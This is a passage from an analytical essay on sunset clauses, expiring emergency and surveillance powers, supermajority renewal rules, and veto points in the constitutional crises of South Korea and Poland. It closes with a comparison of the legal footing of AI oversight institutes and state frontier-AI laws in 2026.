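This change in who needs a majority also makes expiry dangerous to an honest regulator. To repeal an agency's law in the ordinary way, its opponents need majorities in both chambers and a governor who will not veto the bill. When the law is due to expire, either chamber can end the agency by refusing to vote on renewal. The governor can also end it by vetoing the renewal after the session, when legislators can no longer override the veto. A sunset clause would give the government a seventh way to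 stop the five-seat regulator's investigation of a minister, without having to act in public.

### Making continuation the default

The simplest remedy would be to write the safety net into the Sunset Act. If no renewal passed, the agency would continue under its existing law until the next regular session, and the commission would review it again. Patrick would have had no safety net to withhold in 2017, and the House could have rejected the plumbing transfer without closing the board. Something similar happened to the state's police regulator. After its bill failed in 2021, the legislature ordered a second review and in 2023 passed a new bill that required statewide standards for police forces.

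Legislators could postpone difficult reforms for ever. A rule could require each chamber to vote on the commission's bill by a fixed date, with the agency continuing unchanged if the bill failed. Opponents would then have to reject a reform openly instead of letting it run out of time. However, a legislature can usually waive its own procedural rules, so this would work only if voters or the press noticed the waiver.

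A stronger version would reverse the default for the reforms as well, so that the commission's recommendations took effect unless the legislature voted them down. That would keep recommendations from failing through neglect, but it would give twelve people something close to the power to make law. Two presiding officers choose all twelve, and either might want a weaker regulator. Such power would be hard to justify for a body that also reports on its own success.

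Automatic abolition makes more sense where a lapse would do little harm. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, Texas ended 68 types of licence and permit after Sunset reviews, including those for cemetery brokers and guard dog trainers. If a renewal for cemetery brokers failed by accident, few people would suffer before the legislature could correct it. Expiry is also easier to defend for powers that a government uses against its citizens, such as detention or surveillance, because citizens regain a freedom if the legislature does nothing, whereas they lose a protection if a medical regulator expires.

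## Emergency and surveillance powers that expire

An expiry date on a government power protects citizens only if the people who use the power cannot easily renew it themselves. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year, but the president can continue it by publishing a notice, without anyone else's agreement.

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act because earlier emergencies had never ended. A Senate committee had found four still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933, and together they gave the president access to about 470 special powers. The Act's annual expiry date changed little. More than 40 emergencies were in force in 2025, most of them supporting economic sanctions. President Carter declared one of them in November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Iran.

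### Ending an emergency over a veto

The 1976 Act also let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass by simple majority and the president does not sign. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) ruled out this route. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. The immigration authorities let him remain, but the House of Representatives alone cancelled their decision. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. In 1985 Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

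The table compares the two versions with a third rule, under which an emergency would lapse unless both houses approved it. The comparison assumes that every member votes.

| Rule | Votes needed to end the emergency | Votes needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent resolution (1976 Act) | 218 representatives and 51 senators | About half of either house |
| Joint resolution, after a veto (since 1985) | 290 representatives and 67 senators | The president and either 146 representatives or 34 senators |
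| Approval required to continue | None, since either house can end it by not voting | 218 representatives and 51 senators |

Neither house passed a resolution to end an emergency until 2019. That February, Congress refused Donald Trump most of the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border. He declared an emergency and used it to redirect $3.6 billion from military construction. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. A second attempt failed in the Senate that autumn, and the emergency lasted until Joe Biden ended it in January 2021.

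Under the 1976 rule, the Senate's vote would have ended the border emergency after four weeks. If Trump had needed Congress's approval, either house alone could have stopped him by refusing it. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, proposed a similar rule in 2019, under which new emergencies would end after 30 days unless Congress approved them.

An approval rule would also stop a tactic that the House used in 2025. The Act requires quick votes on resolutions to end an emergency, but the Republican majority avoided voting on Trump's tariff emergencies by declaring that the remaining days of the session did not count as calendar days. If emergencies needed approval, avoiding a vote would end them. But Congress would have more than 40 emergencies to renew every year and would probably approve them in one package, so members could reject a doubtful emergency only by dropping the sanctions on Iran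 as well.

### Section 702, deadline by deadline

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does need Congress to renew it. It lets intelligence agencies obtain the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, but it doesn't approve each target. The agencies also get any messages a target sends to an American, and the FBI can search for them by the American's name without a warrant. Most arguments about renewal concern these searches.

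Congress enacted section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and has set a new one at every renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

| Deadline | What Congress did | What changed besides the date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Renewed for five years | Nothing |
| December 2017 | Renewed in January 2018 until the end of 2023, after a short extension | New rules for searches, including a court order in some criminal cases |
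| December 2023 | Extended to April 2024 in the annual defence bill | Nothing |
| April 2024 | Renewed for two years, a few hours late | Stricter approval for searches, but wider powers to collect |
| April 2026 | Extended to 30 April, then to 12 June | No reform of the searches |
| June 2026 | Nothing | The section expired |

Congress had plenty of time in 2012. The Senate Judiciary Committee finished its work in July and the House passed its bill in September, but the full Senate did not debate the matter until the last week of December. Senators proposed four amendments. One would have required an estimate of how many Americans the surveillance affected, and another would have required the release of the surveillance court's important rulings, at least in summary.

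Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, replied that they had "just 4 days" left and that any amendment would put the programme at risk (Congressional Record, *FISA Amendments Act Reauthorization Act of 2012*, 2012). Hennessey's *A Belated FISA Amendment Act Reauthorization Act Update* (2013) reports that she told colleagues she shared the aims of two amendments but voted against them because of the timing. All four amendments failed, and a one-page bill that replaced "2012" with "2017" passed by 73 votes to 23. The Senate had created the urgency by waiting, and it gave senators who sympathised with the amendments a reason to reject them. It may not have decided the result, since each amendment needed 60 votes and the most popular got 43.

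The 2018 renewal required the FBI to obtain a court order before reading Americans' messages in certain criminal investigations. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the FBI never complied with this rule in the six years it was in force. She works for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for a broader warrant requirement.

In 2024 Congress replaced the rule with a ban on searches intended solely to find evidence of a crime, subject to exceptions. The law also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve searches for information about Americans, unless lives were in danger. It let the government demand help from more kinds of companies and use section 702 to gather information on drug trafficking. A proposal to require warrants for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

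The FBI's recorded searches for Americans then fell from roughly 57,000 a year to 5,500, according to Lawfare. The 2024 law can't explain the whole decline, because the number had already fallen from about 119,000 in 2022, according to FBI figures in the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The recorded number may also be too low. *The April 20 FISA deadline is Fake* (2026), a memo by the campaign group Demand Progress, says the FBI used filtering tools to search for Americans without logging the searches as the law required.

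### The lapse of June 2026

The surveillance oversight board published a long report on section 702 in 2023 but lost its quorum in January 2025, so Congress had less independent evidence than before as the 2026 deadline approached. According to Fox News' *FISA showdown*, the House passed a three-year extension on 29 April, but many senators in both parties would not accept its ban on a central bank digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

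Six days later the House rejected a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198. Democrats had said they would not support any extension while Bill Pulte, the housing regulator who had accused Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud, was acting director of national intelligence. According to Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, 19 Republicans also voted no because the bill had no warrant requirement. Section 702 expired the next day.

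Supporters of a warrant requirement had never had the votes to pass one, but because the surveillance powers would expire at the deadline, they only had to help defeat the bill to renew them. Other members could use the deadline in the same way to press their own demands. The Democrats' demand concerned the person who would oversee the surveillance, but the ban on a digital currency was unrelated to it, just as the Texas bathroom bill was unrelated to doctors.

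Collection continued after the law expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders, and the instructions to companies based on them, remain in force until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court had approved a new one-year order on 17 March 2026, so the agencies already had authority to continue for almost another year when Representative Mike Flood said before the April deadline that he feared there would be "blood on our hands".

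Demand Progress called the deadline fake for this reason, and it was right about the law. The surveillance court had settled a similar question in 2008, when it ordered Yahoo to obey an instruction issued under an earlier statute that had since expired. The government's better argument was that companies might refuse to cooperate once the statute had gone, and collection could suffer while the government took them to court. Five months after the lapse, this had not happened on any large scale. Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that collection had not fallen substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted Congress to renew the law so that companies would not start refusing.

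The 17 March 2027 deadline is more serious, because after it the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the person is probably an agent of a foreign power. The government had about 350,000 targets in 2025, far more than a court could consider one by one.

Congress therefore had nine months after the lapse to debate warrants without any immediate loss of intelligence. Supporters of section 702 looked for a way to avoid that debate. After the Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, Jim Himes, who favours renewal and is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, urged Congress to act before the new members arrived. He predicted that they would pass "a very different 702", according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the annual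 defence bill, as Congress had done in 2023. Members who wanted a warrant rule could then stop the renewal only by voting against the whole defence bill, which most would be unwilling to do.

The two houses were still negotiating the defence bill in early December 2026, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Section 702 remained expired, and the agencies were still collecting under the March order.

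### The Patriot Act powers that ended

Three other surveillance powers expired on 15 March 2020, and Congress did not restore them when it rewrote the surveillance law in 2024. Two came from the Patriot Act, which passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its provisions to expire in 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of those provisions permanent but kept end dates for the powers to demand business records and to follow a suspect from one phone to another. It also kept an end date for the third power, created in 2004, to watch foreign terrorism suspects who had no known link to a group.

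The deadlines did produce some useful reviews. The 2006 renewal ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit how the FBI obtained records, and in 2007 he reported widespread misuse of letters demanding customers' data. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business records power to collect data on most Americans' phone calls. The power was due to expire in June 2015, which helped reformers get Congress to pass a law ending bulk collection.

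In 2020 the House voted 278 to 136 to renew the remaining powers, and the Senate passed an amended version by 80 to 16. House leaders cancelled the final vote after Trump threatened a veto and some Democrats demanded more protection for people's web browsing records. The powers ended because the two houses never passed the same text.

The government needed these powers much less than it needed section 702. It could still use them in investigations that had begun before the deadline. A narrower records power from before 2001 came back into force, and the FBI could use subpoenas in criminal cases. The National Security Agency had already shut down its phone records programme in 2019. So the powers' supporters had little reason to make large concessions to get them back.

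### Making each renewal harder

A constitution can also require more votes for later renewals of a power than for the first. Under section 37 of South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, or 201 of 400, and every later one needs 60 per cent, or 240. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote.

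In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed that emergency powers in the United States after a terrorist attack should need increasingly large majorities in Congress to continue. The president could act alone for a week or two. Congress could then extend the emergency for two months by simple majority, for another two months with 60 per cent, and for two more with 70 per cent. Every further extension would need 80 per cent. Ackerman thought that legislators would support almost anything just after an attack and would then get used to the new powers. The rising thresholds would force a government to keep persuading legislators outside its own party.

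In a legislature of 100 seats where the government holds 58 and its support never changes, Ackerman's scale works as follows.

| Renewal | Votes required | Opposition votes the government needs | Members who can end the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51 | None | 50 |
| Second | 60 | 2 | 41 |
| Third | 70 | 12 | 31 |
| Fourth | 80 | 22 | 21 |

Under a simple majority rule, the 58 members could renew the emergency for as long as they kept their seats. Under the South African rule, they would need two opposition votes from the second renewal onwards, which they might get by offering a small party something it wants. To win 22 of the opposition's 42 votes, they would probably need to convince one of the main opposition parties that the danger was still real.

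High thresholds do little while people are frightened. The Patriot Act passed the House by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1, which would have met even the 80 per cent requirement. By the fourth vote, about six months later, a minority could end emergency powers that are still justified. An epidemic or an invasion can easily last longer than that, and 21 members could demand an unrelated concession in return for their votes, as members of the American House did over section 702.

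A later majority could also repeal the scale, as Fidesz did with Hungary's four-fifths rule. Ackerman proposed an ordinary statute, partly because the American constitution is hard to amend. Putting the scale in the constitution would not fully prevent repeal. If amendments need a two-thirds vote, a coalition with 67 of the 100 seats could not pass the third renewal but could abolish the scale.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, South Africa's government took an easier route than declaring a state of emergency under section 37. A minister declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law, which let the government impose a strict lockdown and let the minister extend the measures month by month, without a vote in the Assembly, from March 2020 to April 2022. The comparison is slightly unfair, because section 37 would have allowed the state to suspend some constitutional rights and the disaster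 law did not. But strict rules for one kind of emergency give a government a good reason to use another kind if it can.

### The independent counsel

Congress has also put an expiry date on a check against the government. In 1973, during the Watergate scandal, President Nixon had the special prosecutor investigating him dismissed. Five years later Congress created independent counsels to investigate senior officials. If an initial inquiry found reasonable grounds to go further, the attorney general had to ask a panel of three judges to appoint one. Only the attorney general could dismiss the counsel, and only for good cause. The law expired after five years unless Congress renewed it.

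Congress renewed the independent counsel law in 1983 and 1987. It lapsed in December 1992 because Republicans objected to the long investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. Congress revived it in 1994, and Kenneth Starr's investigation under it led to President Clinton's impeachment. By June 1999 each party had seen its own president investigated and neither had much interest in renewing the law again, which Starr himself had advised the Senate not to do.

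Opponents of the law had good arguments. Independent counsels had no fixed budget or deadline, and Starr's investigation moved from a property deal in Arkansas to the president's affair with an intern. Congress could have limited both the length and the subject of investigations. Instead it let the whole law expire, so no one had to vote for weaker supervision of presidents. The Justice Department replaced the law with its own regulations, which let the attorney general choose a special counsel and dismiss them for cause. The attorney general, whom the president appoints, can also repeal those regulations.

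### What research on temporary laws has found

The law professor Jacob Gersen makes the best general case for expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Legislators know very little just after a crisis, and a renewal lets them use what they have learned since. It also gives them more power over the executive, which has to ask for their votes again. Rebecca Kysar was much more skeptical in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a study of American tax law. Congress routinely renews many temporary tax breaks, and she argued that the expiry dates benefit politicians, because companies have to lobby and donate again before each one.

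John Finn doubted in *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010) that expiry dates had led to much serious reconsideration of anti-terrorism laws. British and German experience gives his view some support. In 1974, after bombs in Birmingham killed 21 people, the British parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days. The Act needed renewal every six months, yet it and its successors remained in force until 2001, when a permanent law replaced them. Germany gave its intelligence services new powers for five years in 2002, extended them three times and made them permanent in 2020.

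A reliable renewal rate is hard to calculate because it depends on when the count stops. All 16 temporary provisions of the Patriot Act survived their first deadline, but two had expired by 2020. If Congress restores section 702 before March 2027, the 2026 lapse might later be counted as a late renewal.

Reviews of temporary laws should also be compared with the scrutiny that permanent laws get. Legislators may debate expiring powers only hurriedly, but they often don't debate permanent ones at all. The debates might improve if legislators received outside evidence earlier, as they did with the 2007 audit of the FBI. Congress had ordered an official outside the FBI to gather the evidence well before the next deadline, so members had time to read it.

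## Veto points in South Korea and Poland

A veto can stop an emergency power before its expiry date. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. Some veto players are institutions, such as a president or a second chamber, and others are parties in a governing coalition.

George Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart and as each becomes more united internally. He counted both chambers of a parliament as one veto player if the same party controls them, because the second will agree to whatever the first has passed.

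The theory predicts how much can change, whether the change is the capture of a court or its repair.

### What a third veto adds

Suppose a change needs the consent of three bodies that decide independently, and each blocks half of harmful changes and a fifth of needed repairs. Then 12.5 per cent of harmful changes pass (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), as do 51.2 per cent of needed repairs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

| Bodies that must consent | Harmful changes that pass | Needed repairs that pass |
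|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32.8% |

Adding a second body stops another 25 per cent of harmful changes but also blocks another 16 per cent of repairs. A third stops another 12.5 per cent of harmful changes and blocks another 12.8 per cent of repairs. If harmful changes and repairs are equally common and equally important, the third body does slightly more harm than good. It is still worth having if a harmful change is harder to undo than a blocked repair, as it often is when a government captures a court.

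These figures assume that the three bodies decide independently. If one party controls all three and they always decide alike, they protect no better than a single body, and a harmful change passes 50 per cent of the time. If that party proposed the change itself, it passes every time. If the party later loses two of the bodies but keeps the third, and the third refuses every repair, no repair passes. The percentages in the table are invented, but the last two results don't depend on them.

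### Martial law in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, faced an opposition that held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly. The opposition was cutting his budget and trying to impeach prosecutors, and he accused it of paralysing the state. At 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024 he declared martial law on television. A military decree that took effect at 11 p.m. banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control.

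Yoon did not need the Assembly's consent to declare martial law, but Article 77 of the constitution requires the president to lift it if 151 members, a majority of the Assembly, demand it. He cannot veto the demand, whereas an American president can veto a resolution that ends an emergency. Article 77 also lets martial law restrict the press and the powers of the government and the courts, but not those of the Assembly, so the decree had no basis for banning the Assembly's work.

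The members still had to reach the chamber. Police closed the gates, let some members through for a while and then closed them again. Many, including the speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed the fence. Soldiers arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get into the building. Assembly staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. At about 1 a.m. the members voted 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law. Yoon complied at about 4.30 a.m.

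Of the 190, 172 came from the opposition, 21 more than it needed, and 18 from Yoon's own party. The result could have been different if Yoon's party had controlled the Assembly. If it had held 170 seats and each side had turned up at the same rate as it did that night, about 145 members would have voted, six fewer than needed.

### Soldiers who held back

South Korea's 1972 constitution also required the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demanded it. In May 1980, when members were due to meet and debate lifting martial law, troops under General Chun Doo-hwan blocked the entrance, and the Assembly never voted.

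In 2024 the army was less obedient. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told commanders to drag members out of the chamber, but the soldiers in the building did not force their way into it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. The helicopters had also come late, because an officer withheld permission to enter restricted airspace while he tried to find out what the flight was for. Thousands of citizens gathered outside and got in the way of military vehicles. The court credited the quick vote to their resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

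The law still mattered because it set a low threshold that the opposition could reach alone, and because the vote gave hesitant officers a clear legal reason to withdraw. But Article 77 could not ensure that legislators got into the building, and there might have been no vote if the troops had arrived an hour earlier or been more willing to use force.

### A court with three empty seats

Removing Yoon was slower. Impeaching him required 200 of the Assembly's 300 votes. On 7 December all but three members of the ruling party stayed away, so only 195 members took part and the motion failed. A week later 204 voted in favour, including at least 12 from Yoon's party. The vote suspended him and sent the case to the Constitutional Court.

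The court has nine seats. It legally needs seven judges to hear a case and six votes to remove a president, however many judges sit. Three seats had been empty since October because the parties in the Assembly could not agree on how to share them. That left six judges, one fewer than the law required, so a single vote against removal would have kept Yoon in office.

The judges had already suspended the seven-judge rule in October, in a case brought by another impeached official, so that the court could keep working. This let them start on Yoon's case, but it remained doubtful whether six judges could lawfully remove a president.

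The Assembly elected three judges on 26 December. The president formally appoints them, but the acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint them until the parties agreed. The Assembly impeached him the next day. His replacement, the finance minister Choi Sang-mok, appointed two of the three on 31 December but not the third, Ma Eun-hyuk. In February the court ruled unanimously that withholding Ma's appointment violated the Assembly's rights, but Choi still did not appoint him.

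With eight judges instead of six, Yoon needed three votes to stay in office rather than one. On 4 April 2025 the court unanimously removed him. Two judges' terms ended two weeks later, so a longer delay would have left the court with six judges again. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, won the presidential election in June, and a criminal court later sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection.

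Although the Constitutional Court had been able to rule on its own quorum, it depended on Choi to fill its vacant seats, and he could have refused as Han did. The Assembly could have impeached Choi as well, but the next acting president might also have refused.

### A Polish majority that could not pass its laws

In Poland the difficulty began in 2015, when the outgoing parliament elected five judges to the 15-member Constitutional Tribunal shortly before losing power. The new majority, led by the national-conservative Law and Justice party (PiS), refused to recognise them and elected five of its own, whom President Andrzej Duda, an ally, swore in. The Tribunal ruled that three of the first five elections had been lawful, but PiS ignored the ruling, according to *What is at stake in Poland’s constitutional tribunal dispute?* (Szczerbiak, 2026). Poles call the three judges who took the disputed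 seats the "understudies".

By the end of 2016, PiS controlled both houses of parliament, and its allies held the presidency and headed the Tribunal. Poland still had all its veto points, but they offered little protection. President Duda vetoed two bills on the courts in July 2017, after mass protests, but signed revised versions that December.

PiS lost its majority in the Sejm, the lower house, in October 2023. Duda remained president until August 2025, and the Tribunal's judges serve for nine years. The parties that formed Donald Tusk's coalition won 248 of the Sejm's 460 seats, enough to pass a bill but not to override a veto. An override takes three-fifths of the members voting, or 276 at full attendance, as naTemat's *Art. 191 Konstytucji jest furtką. To nią Czarzasty chce przepchnąć temat aborcji* explains.

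| | Votes at full attendance |
|---|---|
| Needed to override a veto | 276 |
| Coalition after the 2023 election | 248 |
| Coalition plus the far-right Confederation | 266 |
| Needed to sustain a veto | 185 |
| PiS after the 2023 election | 194 |

Even with every Confederation vote, Tusk would have needed ten PiS members to override a veto. His coalition's 248 members could have done it alone only if at least 47 other members were absent.

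A Polish president can also send a bill to the Tribunal before signing it, a stronger power than the veto because no majority in the Sejm can override it. In September 2024 parliament passed two laws to rebuild the Tribunal, and Duda referred both to the Tribunal itself in October, according to Népszava's *Botrányok közepette nevezte ki a lengyel államfő az alkotmánybíróság új elnökét*. The judges whose seats were in dispute could therefore decide whether anyone could replace them. Duda had already sent the Tribunal a bill that would have let judges, instead of the Sejm, elect the judicial members of the council that nominates judges.

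Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, also resisted the government. In November 2025 he refused to appoint 46 judges to the ordinary courts and promised to veto any law that questioned the status of judges appointed under the PiS reforms, as Antena 3's *Criză politică în Polonia* reported. Poland's government could not amend even a statute on the courts without the president, whereas Hungary's new government could amend the constitution by itself in 2026.

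### Eight judges and five missing oaths

The coalition could fill seats on the Tribunal without a new law, because the Sejm elects the judges by an absolute majority and the president cannot veto an election. For two years it left vacancies empty. It also stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings, and Wójcik, in *Kisilowski*, describes this first strategy as marginalising the Tribunal. Then, on 13 March 2026, the Sejm elected six judges, and by September it had elected eight, a majority of the 15.

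New judges take an oath before the president. Nawrocki accepted it from only two of the first six judges. European Pravda's *Как в Польше появился новый "фронт" в войне между президентом и премьером* (2026) reports his office's explanation that two of the vacancies had arisen during his term and that the Tribunal needed only two more judges to reach its minimum number. Neither reason explains why a president may choose among judges parliament has already elected. If he may, his veto over judges is stronger than his veto over laws, because no majority can override it.

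He eventually refused five of the eight. Those five held their own ceremonies before a notary and sent their oaths to his office, but the Tribunal's chief justice, Bogdan Święczkowski, who had been a senior prosecutor under PiS, would not let them work.

On 30 October one of the five, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, declared that, as the longest-serving judge, she was taking over, and suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for a month. Police surrounded the building and kept Święczkowski out after his supporters had cut through the fence with a power tool, according to Notes from Poland's *Chaos at Poland’s constitutional court* (2026). Nawrocki, who was flying to Senegal, turned his plane around and entered the Tribunal that night.

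Korwin-Piotrowska then called a general assembly of the judges, which needs two-thirds of its members present. Only the eight newly elected judges came, two short of the ten required for a court of 15. Her supporters excluded the two suspended judges and the last remaining understudy from the total, which reduced it to 12 and the requirement to eight.

### The case for acting without a statute

Szczerbiak describes the government's reasoning as "transitional justice", the use of exceptional measures to restore legality after PiS had violated it. The president and the Tribunal blocked every repair law the government tried to pass. In December 2025 the European Union's Court of Justice had ruled that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court. The government also argued that the president's role in the oath is purely ceremonial and that Święczkowski was paralysing the Tribunal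 by keeping out elected judges.

European institutions supported much of this. In May 2026 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Poland not to obstruct the judges while their case was pending. In October the Venice Commission said that the president has no power to reassess judges elected by the Sejm, and that in these circumstances they may take the oath in another way. Poland's ombudsman, Sylwia Gregorczyk-Abram, cited both in Rzeczpospolita's *RPO* and argued that the judges had defended the constitution within its limits. She added that citizens with tax or benefit cases had gone without a working constitutional court for years.

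Nawrocki and PiS call the takeover a coup. They say that the constitution requires judges to take their oath before the president, and that a government may not choose which of the Tribunal's rulings to recognise. Their argument about the oath is weak, because the requirement comes from an ordinary statute of 2016 and the constitution provides only that the Sejm elects the judges. But the government must obey statutes too, and it relied on an informal ceremony because it could not change this one.

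Their objection to the quorum is much stronger. Eight judges were enough only because of the suspensions, which Korwin-Piotrowska had ordered herself while her own membership of the court was in dispute. If this is lawful, any group of judges can reach a quorum by first suspending its opponents. European Pravda's *Як конституційна криза у Польщі вдарила по прем’єру Туску* (2026) reported that Polish constitutional scholars, many of whom had no sympathy for Święczkowski, rejected the calculation.

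The government's refusal to publish rulings is also hard to defend as a general practice. It had good reason to doubt rulings in which an understudy took part. But by November 2026 it had left 85 rulings unpublished, and a future government could use the same method against a court it merely disliked.

### Two chief justices

In November, both sides sought support from other institutions. The central bank, whose governor PiS had chosen, froze the Tribunal's accounts after a complaint from Święczkowski, saying it could not tell who had authority over them. According to Gândul's *Criza politică din Polonia se adâncește*, Korwin-Piotrowska said the court could no longer pay anybody. The central bank had cut off the court's money, one of the six ways to stop the five-seat regulator, without a vote in parliament.

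On 18 November the Supreme Court held that only judges who have sworn the oath in the president's presence can issue valid Tribunal rulings, and that rulings take effect even if the government does not publish them. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, replied that the resolution was invalid because unlawfully appointed judges had issued it, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026). Poland thus had no court whose decision on the dispute both sides would accept.

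The judges around Korwin-Piotrowska lifted Święczkowski's immunity in four criminal cases but refused to let prosecutors arrest him, according to LB.ua's *У Польщі зняли імунітет із голови і віцеголови Конституційного трибуналу* (2026). They later extended his suspension to 12 months, and he called them "robed usurpers", as Notes from Poland reported in *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026). In early December, Korwin-Piotrowska's side announced another assembly for the 17th, but Święczkowski's deputy said he had called no such meeting.

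By then the coalition was planning to use the Tribunal to get around the president's vetoes, since he cannot veto its judgments. On 30 November Nawrocki vetoed two bills that would have relaxed the abortion law. The next day the speaker of the Sejm, Włodzimierz Czarzasty, signed an application asking the Tribunal to strike down the criminal penalties for performing or assisting an abortion with the woman's consent. He also announced a second application, on when abortion is legal.

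The first application is an ordinary use of the speaker's powers. The second reopens a question that the full Tribunal decided in 2020, when PiS members of parliament likewise asked the judges to make a change they did not want to vote on themselves. Only a full bench, normally 11 judges, can depart from that ruling, and the retired Tribunal judge Stanisław Biernat doubted that anyone could now assemble that many, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Trybunał Konstytucyjny dodatkową izbą parlamentu. Eksperci o omijaniu prezydenta*.

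Other politicians and lawyers want to replace the whole Tribunal by amending the constitution. Mikowski's *Powstał nowy plan resetu TK. Osiem artykułów zakończyłoby kryzys* describes one draft, under which the Sejm would elect seven judges and the Senate five, each by a three-fifths vote, and the president would appoint three. The first terms would be staggered. The present judges would stay until parliament agreed on successors, so anyone who preferred them would have a reason to block replacements, as in Germany. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the Sejm, and the two largest groups there, Tusk's Civic Coalition and PiS, reject a similar plan from a smaller governing party.

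On 4 December, the judge Mariusz Królikowski (2026) warned in *Jak wyjść z impasu wokół TK?* that without such a reset, every change of government would bring another forcible replacement of judges. Poland's next parliamentary election is due in autumn 2027.

### Cancelling an act or consenting to every change

The Korean kind of veto protects better. It applied to one exceptional act, and using it restored the ordinary law that had been in force a few hours earlier. An Assembly could also cancel martial law that the country needed, for example during an invasion, but the president could declare it again as soon as the members changed their minds. A mistaken veto in Poland can last as long as the president's five-year term.

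Requiring consent to every change protects existing arrangements, which is valuable while the courts are independent. If Duda had been an opponent of PiS in 2015, he could have refused to swear in the judges it elected to seats that were already filled, and vetoed the laws that followed. But a party strong enough to capture a court has often won the presidency as well, so the president is likely to allow the capture and then block the other side's attempts to repair the damage. It makes more sense to require consent only for a few changes that are very hard to reverse, such as adding seats to a court, and to let someone else decide if the bodies involved cannot agree.

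Some of the worst obstruction in both countries came from steps that were supposed to be formalities. Han and Choi would not appoint judges the Assembly had elected, and Nawrocki would not hear the oaths of judges the Sejm had elected. A deadline could prevent this by letting an elected judge take office automatically if the president has not acted within, for instance, two weeks. Poland could adopt that rule by ordinary statute, but Nawrocki would have to sign it.

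## How AI oversight bodies are constituted in 2026

Poland's government could not simply abolish a Constitutional Tribunal it distrusted, because the constitution provides for one. But the American and British institutes that test the most capable AI models have no statute of their own, and a minister could close either without a vote in the legislature. The European Union's AI Office is backed by a law and can have developers fined, but it is part of the European Commission. In the United States, three states set the binding safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

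| Body or law | Legal basis | Who appoints and dismisses its head | Who pays | What it can compel | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Executive decision | The Commerce Secretary | Congress, through the department's budget | Nothing | An order from the secretary |
| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The department | Nothing | A ministerial decision |
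| EU AI Office | Commission decision of 2024 and the AI Act | The European Commission | The EU budget | Documents, access to models, restrictions on a model, fines | The Commission can reorganise it; its powers last until Parliament and the Council amend the Act |
| EU scientific panel | AI Act | The Commission selects the members | The EU budget | Nothing directly; it can alert the AI Office | An amendment to the Act |
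| California's SB 53 | State law of 2025 | Voters elect the attorney general, who enforces it | The state budget | Published safety plans and incident reports | Repeal, or a federal law that overrides it |
| New York's RAISE Act | State law of 2025, in force from January 2027 | The governor appoints the financial superintendent, whose department houses the new AI office | Fees from large developers | Registration, safety plans and incident reports | Repeal, or a federal law that overrides it |
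| Illinois's SB 315 | State law of 2026 | Voters elect the attorney general, who enforces it | Developers pay their own auditors | Safety plans, incident reports and a yearly outside audit | Repeal, or a federal law that overrides it |

### Institutes without a statute

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The British government also renamed its institute without legislation in 2025, replacing "safety" with "security". Renaming an institute does little harm, but a minister could just as easily change its priorities, replace its director or merge it into another office.

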